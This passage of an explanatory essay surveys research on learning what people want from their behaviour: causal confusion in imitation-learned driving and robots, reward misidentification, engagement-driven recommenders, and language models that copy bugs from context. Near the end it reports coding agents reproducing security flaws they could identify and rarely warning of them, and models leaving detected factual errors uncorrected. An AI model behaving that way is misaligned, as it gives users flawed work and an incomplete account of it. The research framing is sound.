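| Interventions per 100 metres | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here measures how improbable the program found the expert's real actions. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, the program with history typically gave the right action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the one without. So the program with history predicted the driving better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions per 100 metres. (The distances and the rates don't convert into each other, probably because the researchers averaged each of them over separate runs.)

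De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result fits that explanation, but it doesn't show what the program was relying on. The car's recent path does reveal the previous action, as the brake light does. However, a program with more inputs also has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar, and that alone could make it drive worse. The results also varied a lot between runs.

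*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the misleading cue is easier to identify. The program drove through a simulated town and knew its own speed. In the recordings, a car that was standing still, at a red light for instance, nearly always stayed still in the next moment, so the program learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Collecting more recordings could make its driving worse, because most of them showed the same few ordinary situations. To counter this, the researchers also trained the program to estimate its speed from the camera picture, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights.

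### Choosing among a billion possible explanations

De Haan and colleagues propose a more general remedy. If a situation has n variables, each one either influences the demonstrator or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. With 30 variables, that is about a billion. Instead of training a separate imitator for each set, they train a single network that can act as any of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

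X is the list of variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros marking which of them to use. ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item, which sets every variable whose entry in G is 0 to zero. The network f also receives G, so that it can distinguish a variable that was set to zero from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, G changes at random. Afterwards, choosing a particular G gives an imitator that uses only the variables whose entry in G is 1.

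The researchers then choose G in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** They run the imitators, find the situations in which different choices of G lead to the most disagreement, and ask the expert what to do there. In the driving example, they might ask about an empty road with the light on.
- **Reward.** They run one imitator at a time and record its total reward, such as its score in a game. From these totals, they estimate how much each variable helps or hurts, and try promising combinations more often. This avoids testing all 2ⁿ.

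In the hill and hopping tasks, choosing by reward found the right causes, and within tens of runs the imitator did nearly as well as one that had never seen the previous action. Expert queries closed only part of the gap, but they still did better than DAgger, a widely used method in which the expert keeps labelling the situations the imitator gets into and the imitator trains on those labels. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task.

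The Atari results were more mixed. Choosing by reward removed the harm from the extra symbol in two games and reduced it in the third, but expert queries didn't work. De Haan and colleagues think they failed because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

The method also needs each variable to stand for one thing. Single pixels don't, so for the Atari games another network first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. When the researchers mixed the variables together in the hill task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when choosing by reward and from −140 to −165 when using expert queries. They did not test the method on realistic driving. Choosing by reward would be awkward there because someone would have to define good driving, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. The bad imitators would also have to drive before anyone could identify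 them.

### A spoon behind the head

Knowing the driver's goal would help, since someone who wants to avoid hitting pedestrians has no reason to watch the brake light. But a program that learns goals can make the same kind of mistake, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In preference-based learning, a person picks the better recording in each pair. A program fits a reward function to these choices, using the Boltzmann formula for two options, and a robot then trains to maximize that reward.

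The researchers used three simulated robot tasks, with 52,326 comparisons for each. They calculated the answers from a known reward function, so they could check what the program had learned.

| Task | Learned reward: accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
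| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from in front, and the program learned to prefer a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. If a spoon ten centimetres in front of the mouth counts as +10 and a spoon at the mouth as 0, then a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth counts as −10 and is rated better than either. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head. The learned reward function gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for proper feeding.

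Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward function passes its tests but leads to bad behaviour when a robot maximises it. A cloned driver gets into unfamiliar situations through its own errors, but a robot that maximises a mistaken reward function has an incentive to seek them out. The reaching robot, for example, learned to fold its arm and spin very fast, because speed was slightly correlated with success in the recordings.

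Removing irrelevant variables such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter and the program had only learned incorrectly how it matters. Leaving out relevant information made performance worse. In a test where the reward program could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Errors in the comparisons also made behaviour worse, though accuracy on new comparisons stayed high.

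### Asking the demonstrator what matters

The demonstrator usually knows which objects matter, so one solution is to ask. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup that always has a bowl beside it. The robot may learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl, and fail when somebody puts the bowl away. (The examples in a language model's prompt can be ambiguous in the same way.) Their method lets the person attach physical markers to the cup and the coffee machine, and say things like "pick up the cup". A program uses the markers and words to filter out everything else in the camera picture. The robot needs the markers and words only during training. In a user study, robots trained this way did better than robots trained in other ways for the same amount of teaching time.

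This works only if people know what they are responding to. They sometimes seem not to, as when the coffee drinkers overrated their tiredness, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some visual cues are subconscious. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses the demonstrator's gaze, so the demonstrator doesn't have to explain anything. But gaze has a drawback, because a good driver also glances at the dashboard.

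Neither method helps when the recording leaves out something important. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline fares. The staff who set them know about seasonal demand, but the data doesn't include it. Changing operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, also affect the final prices. The recorded price is therefore the one the staff intended plus an accidental part:

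a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t°) + u_t^ε

Here a_t is the price at time t, π_E is the experts' policy, s_t is the recorded situation, u_t° is the seasonal demand, and u_t^ε is the effect of the costs. The costs also affect the recorded situation, so an ordinary imitator learns a false connection between situation and price.

Shao and colleagues get round this with old records. If the accidental part has no connection with what it was k steps earlier, records from at least k steps ago contain no information about the present accident, but they still help to predict the present situation and contain some information about the season. The program uses them to predict the current situation, then learns prices from that prediction instead of from the situation itself. In a simulation of the airline, this method came closer to the experts than the others tested, while ordinary cloning did little better than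 random pricing. The advantage shrank as k increased from 1 to 20. The method also assumes that the accidental part is added to the intended action, and that someone knows a safe value for k, which the data generally can't confirm.

Leaving out a misleading measurement is sometimes enough. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated ant-like robot crosses a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Imitators that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes, while those that ignore it learn to find their way from their position and joint movements.

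### Large models and the same mistake

The networks of 2019 were small, but models trained on huge amounts of text and pictures can also choose a task by its background instead of the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. Two well-known models, π₀ and π₀.₅, ignored the instruction and attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% and 100% of trials. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did this, but it completed only 10% of the swapped tasks. Versions of SmolVLA built on other vision-language models were more easily misled by the same data, so the data alone doesn't explain the mistake.

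To fix this, the researchers trained a second program to guess the task from the model's processing of the picture, while training the visual part of the model to make guessing harder. This makes it harder for the model to infer the task from the picture, so it relies more on the instruction. With π₀, this reduced use of the shortcut from 99% of trials to none and raised success from 0% to 48%. With π₀.₅, it failed in one of three training runs. The researchers deliberately made each camera angle match one task, so these results show that large models can still be misled, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

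History still causes trouble. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested real robots on four tasks that require memory, such as putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl. Average success was 14% when the robots saw only the present and 13% when they also saw the past. With history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with nothing in its gripper. When a vision-language model picked out a few key moments from the past, average success rose to 54%. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the trouble to demonstrations covering only a few of the enormous number of possible histories. In one task, a robot with the full history caught up when given enough extra demonstrations.

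More data may not always be enough. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) used a simulator that produced effectively unlimited fresh demonstrations. Giving the robots history still made them perform worse, even though it improved their predictions. Park and Levine suggest that the robots may be copying their previous action, or that the extra inputs may make them more sensitive to unfamiliar situations, but they leave the question open. A result in *MOON* (2026) seems to favour the second explanation, at least for robots that navigate. Most of the harm from history remained when the researchers replaced it with copies of the current view or with random noise, neither of which shows past movements to copy.

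Driving programs have this problem too. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a program can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions, without any view of the road. Asking a model to explain its decisions may not reveal this. In one benchmark the paper describes, models' accuracy on questions about causes did not correlate with their accuracy in predicting the car's path. A more direct test is to turn on the brake light when the road is empty and see whether the car stops.

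## Recommenders that take clicks for wishes

The driving program relied on the wrong cue, but a program can also predict people's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what they want. This is a risk for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show someone. They usually choose by predicting what the person will click on, watch or buy.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The milk never runs out. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to limit how much they ate by buying only a few small bags. Since the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders more and larger ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

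The pantry's maker profits only if owners like the pantry and isn't trying to sell snacks, and the pantry's predictions are accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues call the difficulty an inversion problem because the designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference, but have to work backwards from data that record only behaviour. More data would help the pantry predict what the owner will eat, but wouldn't show whether the owner is glad to have eaten it. Similarly, a submarine's crew can time a sonar echo, but can't turn that time into a distance without knowing how sound travels in water.

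The problem also arises when programs learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a program trained to predict their diagnoses will also learn from the ones they made while tired.

### One more video

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe the problem mathematically. In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and like Beth on her way to the café, she foresees what her impulsive self will do. The model uses four numbers:

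- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call moreishness.

On average, a visit then has this length and benefit:

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

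benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit she wants. The second covers the items she looks at after she has had enough, each of which lowers her benefit by W and gives her nothing. If the benefit would be negative, she stays away.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more moreish items.

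| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured success by the length of visits would record steady improvement as a user's visits grew longer, until she quit. This may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

Better content can lengthen visits just as much. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 8/9, she also looks at nine items, but the benefit is 9 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by the length of her visit.

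Some moreishness can leave the reflective self better off if the items that hook people are also the ones they value. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption like the one in the doughnut program.

### Quick choices on Facebook

If impulsive choices cause recommenders to misjudge what people want, the errors should be largest when recommenders learn from quick choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by studying people's tendency to favour their own group, which can be stronger when they choose without thinking.

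In one experiment, 981 people chose films from recommendations under randomly assigned names that suggested the recommender's race and gender. With fifteen minutes to choose, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. With five minutes and a fast-moving clock, the figure was 3.1 points. In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no clear favouritism at either speed. But in both experiments, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices favoured people's own group more than one trained on the unhurried choices.

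The researchers then studied two Facebook programs. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people say they choose more carefully. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens with interviewers and rated how much they wanted to see each post by a person among the first 60 in their feed. When people wanted to see two posts equally, News Feed placed the one by someone of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers also checked friend suggestions for 436 users and found no such gap. They then compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India, and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed and again no clear gap in friend suggestions.

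One place in sixty is a small difference, but what people said they wanted also made little difference to the ranking. The own-race posts they wanted least appeared about as high as other posts that they wanted somewhat more. The researchers hadn't told people that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it, which makes it less likely that people were hiding a bias when they rated the posts.

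It is less clear that quick choices caused the gap. The two programs do different jobs, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The interviewers also asked people how much they wanted to see a post, but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. People may know someone well without wanting them as a friend, so the result for friend suggestions is weak evidence that learning from careful choices solves the problem.

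### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a simple list of the newest tweets from accounts a user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that each method would have shown each of 806 American users. Each user then saw the tweets from both lists in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

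The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in tweets | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets: political tweets only | −0.18 |

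The engagement ranking matched people's stated wishes slightly better than chronological order overall, but worse for political tweets. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

The researchers also re-ranked a set of about twenty tweets for each user by the user's stated wishes. The new top ten were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. On Facebook, by contrast, people's stated wishes favoured their own race or religion less than News Feed did. Perhaps people favour their political side deliberately, or perhaps the twenty tweets included few civil tweets from opponents and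 a larger selection might have given a different result.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a related mismatch after Twitter became X. In late 2024, 715 American users reported their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and a language model identified the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the ranking promoted tended to correlate slightly negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and when the researchers repeated the study, they found a very slight match for Republicans.

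### Better evidence than clicks

A platform can survey a few people and use their answers to correct its predictions for everyone. Agan and colleagues propose training a program to identify the kinds of post people click on more than they say they want to, then ranking those posts lower. Similarly, a survey might show that middle-aged pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes regret it less.

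Surveys could also help a platform recognise moreish content. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so their rankings still depend mostly on engagement.

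Platforms could also give more weight to actions that take thought. Commenting usually takes more thought than letting a video play, so if people watch something a lot but seldom do anything more deliberate with it, they may be watching on impulse.

The X study suggests a difficulty with this approach. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies barely did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. The study recorded few replies, so those figures are rough. Still, someone may write a careful reply because she objects to a post. She intends to object, and seeing more posts like it is at most a side effect. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A platform therefore needs to consider why people do something as well as how much thought they put into it.

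Return visits may be better evidence than long ones, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to visit. If a change makes visits longer but drives some people away, the new content is probably more moreish. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the Twitter paper, mention a "System 2" recommender, which uses the timing of return visits to estimate whether its recommendations serve people's considered preferences. But people may also return out of habit, like the cinema-goers who kept eating stale popcorn. Another test is to have the app suggest a break. If many people leave as soon as it does, impulse was probably keeping them there.

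### Asking in ordinary words

People can also tell a recommender what they want, but buttons such as "See less often" have not worked well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, cite research showing that people rarely use such controls, and that the controls often have little effect. Their own program accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "Never recommend me war movies". To build it, they had a language model judge how well films matched a wide range of invented requests, then trained a smaller model to approximate those judgements quickly. The program adds the result to the usual score:

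score = usual score + w × match with the request

The weight w determines how much the request counts against predicted engagement.

Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried the program for eight minutes alongside ordinary filters, and used the filters alone for another eight. On seven-point scales, they rated their control over the recommendations 5.4 with the program and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with the program and 14% without it, so Carroll and colleagues concluded that the program had not reduced engagement. But a study of 19 people could have missed a modest drop. Pressing a button labelled "Interested" is also closer to stating a preference than to watching a film, so the result doesn't show whether people would have watched what they asked for.

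Meta lets people on Instagram and Facebook see and edit a list of their interests, which a language model writes from their recent activity. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report that 393 users who checked their lists rated about 88.5% of the entries accurate. Of the entries that users rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested, and another 29% reflected passing interests.

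People's edits affected what they saw. On average, Instagram showed people a matching video the same day for about 80% of the interests they added. In a randomised test, turning off the features that respond to added interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points.

People also liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10% less time on each one.

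There are at least two possible explanations. The other videos may have been harder to stop watching, in which case likes are the better guide to what people want. Or people may have asked for subjects they wished they were interested in, and liked the videos without much wanting to watch them. Also, about 13% of the matching videos were off topic, which may explain some of the skips.

Other researchers want to learn people's reasons without asking for them. *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests using language models to read the comments and reviews people already write, since these can explain a choice, which a click can't.

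### Reasons to trust the clicks

Economists have often trusted people's choices more than their statements. As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) points out, people's stated preferences tend to reflect their ideals, their intentions or what they think others will approve of. A man who asks for long history documentaries and then watches football clips may have described who he would like to be.

Even sincere answers can be hard to apply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 actual responses. People who said they valued a quality gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, but not to responses that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Features the survey didn't ask about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely related to the ratings. The text-based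 measures may have been poor, but a program that acts on people's stated wishes must somehow measure whether a response or a video fits them.

Another objection is that ignoring people's choices can be paternalistic. A platform that hides what people click on, because it has decided they would disapprove on reflection, may just be imposing its designers' tastes. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a person's "true" preferences, and the example of Alice's walk to the doughnut shop showed that the calmer preference doesn't always have the better claim. But ranking by engagement isn't neutral either, because it favours one kind of evidence about what people want over another.

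*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a video platform made late-night reminders to go to sleep slightly more likely to appear for randomly chosen users. The recommender kept learning from how those users behaved, and the change had lasting, unexpected effects on the rest of their feeds and on how they used the platform.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker when people ask for the restriction themselves. Someone who asks not to see political posts after eight in the evening is limiting her own later choices, as Beth did by taking the longer route. The platform still has to decide what to do if she asks to see them at nine.

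## Language models that copy the errors in their examples

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a text. People who make one mistake often make another, so a bug in a program helps the model predict the code that follows, even though the bug isn't evidence that the programmer wanted it.

Suppose half the programmers whose work a model reads in training are careful and get 5% of their functions (pieces of a program that each do one job) wrong. The other half are careless and get 30% wrong. At the start of a new file, the model should assign a 17.5% chance to the first function being wrong. If the first three functions are all wrong, the programmer is almost certainly careless, and the chance that the fourth is wrong rises to 30%. If the first three are right, it falls to 12%.

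A model that writes what it predicts will therefore write more bugs when its examples contain bugs. But the careful and careless programmers all wanted their functions to work, so the three failures are no evidence of what this programmer was trying to do.

### One wrong sign

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, give an example about a bank account. The program receives a list of deposits (positive numbers) and withdrawals (negative numbers), and should report whether the balance ever falls below zero. The programmer has got this far:

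```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

The last line subtracts each transaction when it should add it with `+=`. The obvious way to finish is to return True as soon as `balance < 0`, and False if that never happens. With that ending, a customer who deposits 1 and then 2 appears overdrawn after the first deposit.

A helpful colleague would change the sign. Leaving the sign alone and checking for `balance > 0` would also work, because the program's balance is now the negative of the real one. Hardly anyone writes a program that way, so a model that predicts text is unlikely to. CodeGen, an early code-writing model, wrote a different ending when the sign was wrong, but that ending was wrong too.

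Dinh and colleagues call the wrong sign a potential bug because it becomes a bug only if someone completes the program in a way that makes it fail.

### Worse code than the model could write

OpenAI researchers had measured the problem two years earlier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex. They gave Codex 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one version the example solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as counting one item too few.

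Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after clean ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model, as we would expect if larger models are better at picking up signs of a careless author. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

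The researchers called this misalignment rather than incompetence because the same model wrote better code when the examples were good. They thought it unlikely that buggy examples confused Codex merely by being unfamiliar, since its training data contained plenty of bad code. However, Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so the correct examples were probably helping, which may explain part of the gap between correct and buggy examples.

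Dinh and colleagues put the mistake in the unfinished program itself. They made 1,896 test cases by reversing an operator, as in the bank example. They made a second set from programs that competitors had submitted to coding contests and then corrected. The table shows how often the two-billion-parameter version of CodeGen produced a working program.

| What CodeGen started from | Reversed operators | Real contest mistakes |
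|---|---|---|
| Correct partial program | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Partial program with a potential bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Partial program removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Suspicious line rewritten first | 24.9% | 7.2% |

With one potential bug in it, the partial program was worse than no partial program at all. But in the second row CodeGen could only add to the existing code, and a good programmer who couldn't change the earlier lines would also struggle. The last row is more informative about repair. The researchers found the suspicious line by looking for where the programmer's text differed most from a model's prediction, so prediction can help to locate a mistake as well as to continue it.

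Models can also reproduce a bug that isn't in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs that programmers had since fixed in public Java projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and CodeLlama, the code before the faulty line and asked them to continue it. In one case, the programmer had typed `p1` where a different object, `p2`, belonged, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

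On average, the models wrote about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151). GPT-4 got 12.27% of the bug-prone lines right, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. Of the models' bugs, 44.44% were identical to the historical bugs, rising to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

The models may have memorised these bugs, since the projects are public. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, checked this with small models whose training data they could search. Models were more likely to write a bug if they had seen it in training, while having seen only the fix helped very little. Yet the models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when neither was in the data, which memorisation can't explain. A person had originally made each of these mistakes, so the wrong line was presumably a natural thing to type, and a model that has learned how people write code is likely to write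 it too.

### Repair and copying in 2026

Whether a language model repeats an error or corrects it depends on what usually follows errors of that kind. A writer who types "teh" nearly always continues as if it said "the", so a model's best prediction is to do the same. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean text could sometimes recover from misspelt or missing words.

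A model can also detect a bug without fixing it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes an internal pattern in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responds to errors in code. In one test, a function for adding two numbers contained the misspelling "rihgt", and the model correctly predicted an error message. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model gave the sum as if the code had no error. With the pattern still suppressed and a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the function without the misspelling.

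The best evidence on current models comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running files. The researchers chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once left a security flaw, removed the code there, and asked agents to write it again from a description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure or mostly flawed.

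In one task, the new code needed to check that incoming data would fit in the space set aside for it. GPT-5.6 Sol included this check only when a neighbouring file had a similar one. Over all the tasks, its code was secure in 91 of 100 attempts when the surrounding code was secure and 42 of 100 when it was flawed. The researchers also tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All five agents did worse with flawed surrounding code, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average gap of 35.4.

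The researchers picked places where a flaw was likely and similar code was nearby, so the gap in everyday work is probably smaller. The gap averaged only 7.8 points in a second experiment, where three of the agents wrote new web applications beside existing ones they did not need to read.

That second experiment also suggests that these agents copy errors for a somewhat different reason than Codex did. Flaws of a kind that couldn't arise in the new application made little consistent difference to the agents' code, though they should have made it worse if the agents inferred a careless author from any flaw they saw. The agents seem to have used particular pieces of code as templates, whereas the buggy examples that harmed Codex were solutions to unrelated problems.

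The researchers showed three of the agents the flawed code they had written for the C and C++ projects and asked each whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the copying. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of cases. The experiment supports that explanation, because changing the similar code changed what the agents wrote. This evidence matters because a model's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong, as the coffee drinkers' explanations of their habits were.

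The agents rarely mentioned the problem unless they were asked such a question. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw at the end of 11.8% of its faulty attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

When repair is the whole task, the best models do it well if there are few bugs. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could fix machine-learning projects into which another model had put bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of 22 projects with one bug, but only 3 of 22 with ten. With ten bugs, it still restored 92% of the original performance on average, so it often fixed the bugs that hurt the score most and left others in place.

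The same thing happens outside programming. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), eight models often carried out routine requests without correcting a factual error in them, although there were signs inside the models that they had detected it. They let errors pass at rates from 19% to 90%. Current models can often find an error when asked to look for one, but they can't be relied on to correct or even mention it while doing something else.

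### Examples that fit two rules

Examples can mislead a model even when they contain no errors. Suppose a prompt labels "The researcher is in the museum" X and "The bear is in the meadow" Y. The rule could be that X means a human or that X means indoors. These rules give different labels to "The bear is in the museum", and the examples don't show which rule the person intended.

Both rules predict the examples perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the examples give no reason to prefer one over the other. The learner will still favour whichever rule it favoured beforehand, and a learner that favoured neither would have to guess.

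*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called AmbiBench, built from six rules of this kind arranged in pairs. Given two examples and an instruction that left out the rule, people mostly guessed, and so did many models. But people were right every time when the rule was whether the sentence contained a negation such as "may not", apparently because negations stand out to them. So people have biases of this kind too, and in this case their bias happened to match the intended rule.

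More examples help if they distinguish between the rules. When the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of ruling one of them out, so after five examples the chance that both still fit is about 6%. If the features always occur together, even a thousand examples won't rule either one out.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately used examples in which two features predicted the same label. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film, and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant. They then tested two versions of GPT-3 on reviews where the features conflicted, such as positive reviews of restaurants. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over topic. That is a sensible guess about what someone sorting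 reviews would want, but it is wrong if the person meant to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews.

Newer and larger models can't recover information that the examples leave out. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The answer could be Washington, as the capital, or New York, as the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would have ruled out capitals.

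In an experiment published in October 2026, models saw eight examples and then had to name the sport that went with a country. Some examples used distinctive national sports, which pointed to one rule, while others used sports that could go with a country for several reasons.

| Model | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.4% correct | 55.9% correct |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2% correct | 60.2% correct |

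Better examples raised accuracy by about 40 points, while using a model nearly eight times as large raised it by about 4. The two sets of examples also named different sports, so some of the ambiguous examples may have suggested a wrong rule instead of leaving the rule unclear.

### What instruction training changes

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on good answers to instructions, or on people's ratings of its answers. The model still produces one word at a time, but it learns to continue a request with the kind of answer people approve of, which may be quite different from what the prompt's author would have written next.

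Instruction training helps a model make better use of what people tell it. Si and colleagues tried several ways to steer two versions of GPT-3 towards the less usual feature, such as the topic or length of a review. The older version, davinci, had only learned to predict text, while text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often each version followed the intended feature when the two features disagreed, averaged over many tasks.

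| Added to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Labels that named the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use it | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that separated the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

The instruction had no effect on davinci but raised text-davinci-002's figure by 24 points. Even so, text-davinci-002 followed the feature it had been told to use only 55% of the time. It had started with a stronger bias towards the usual feature. The training made the model more responsive to instructions, but may also have caused this stronger bias by exposing it to similar tasks with the standard answers.

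Language models did better on AmbiBench. When the instruction stated the rule, people were nearly perfect, and only the largest models that were also trained on human feedback came close. With up to twenty examples and no stated rule, text-davinci-002 did better than people, though the people were online workers who may not have been paying full attention. Tamkin and colleagues also trained ordinary models on ambiguous prompts, and these models then did much better on ambiguous tasks they had never seen. Training on unambiguous prompts had no such effect, presumably because a model can learn those without comparing two possible rules.

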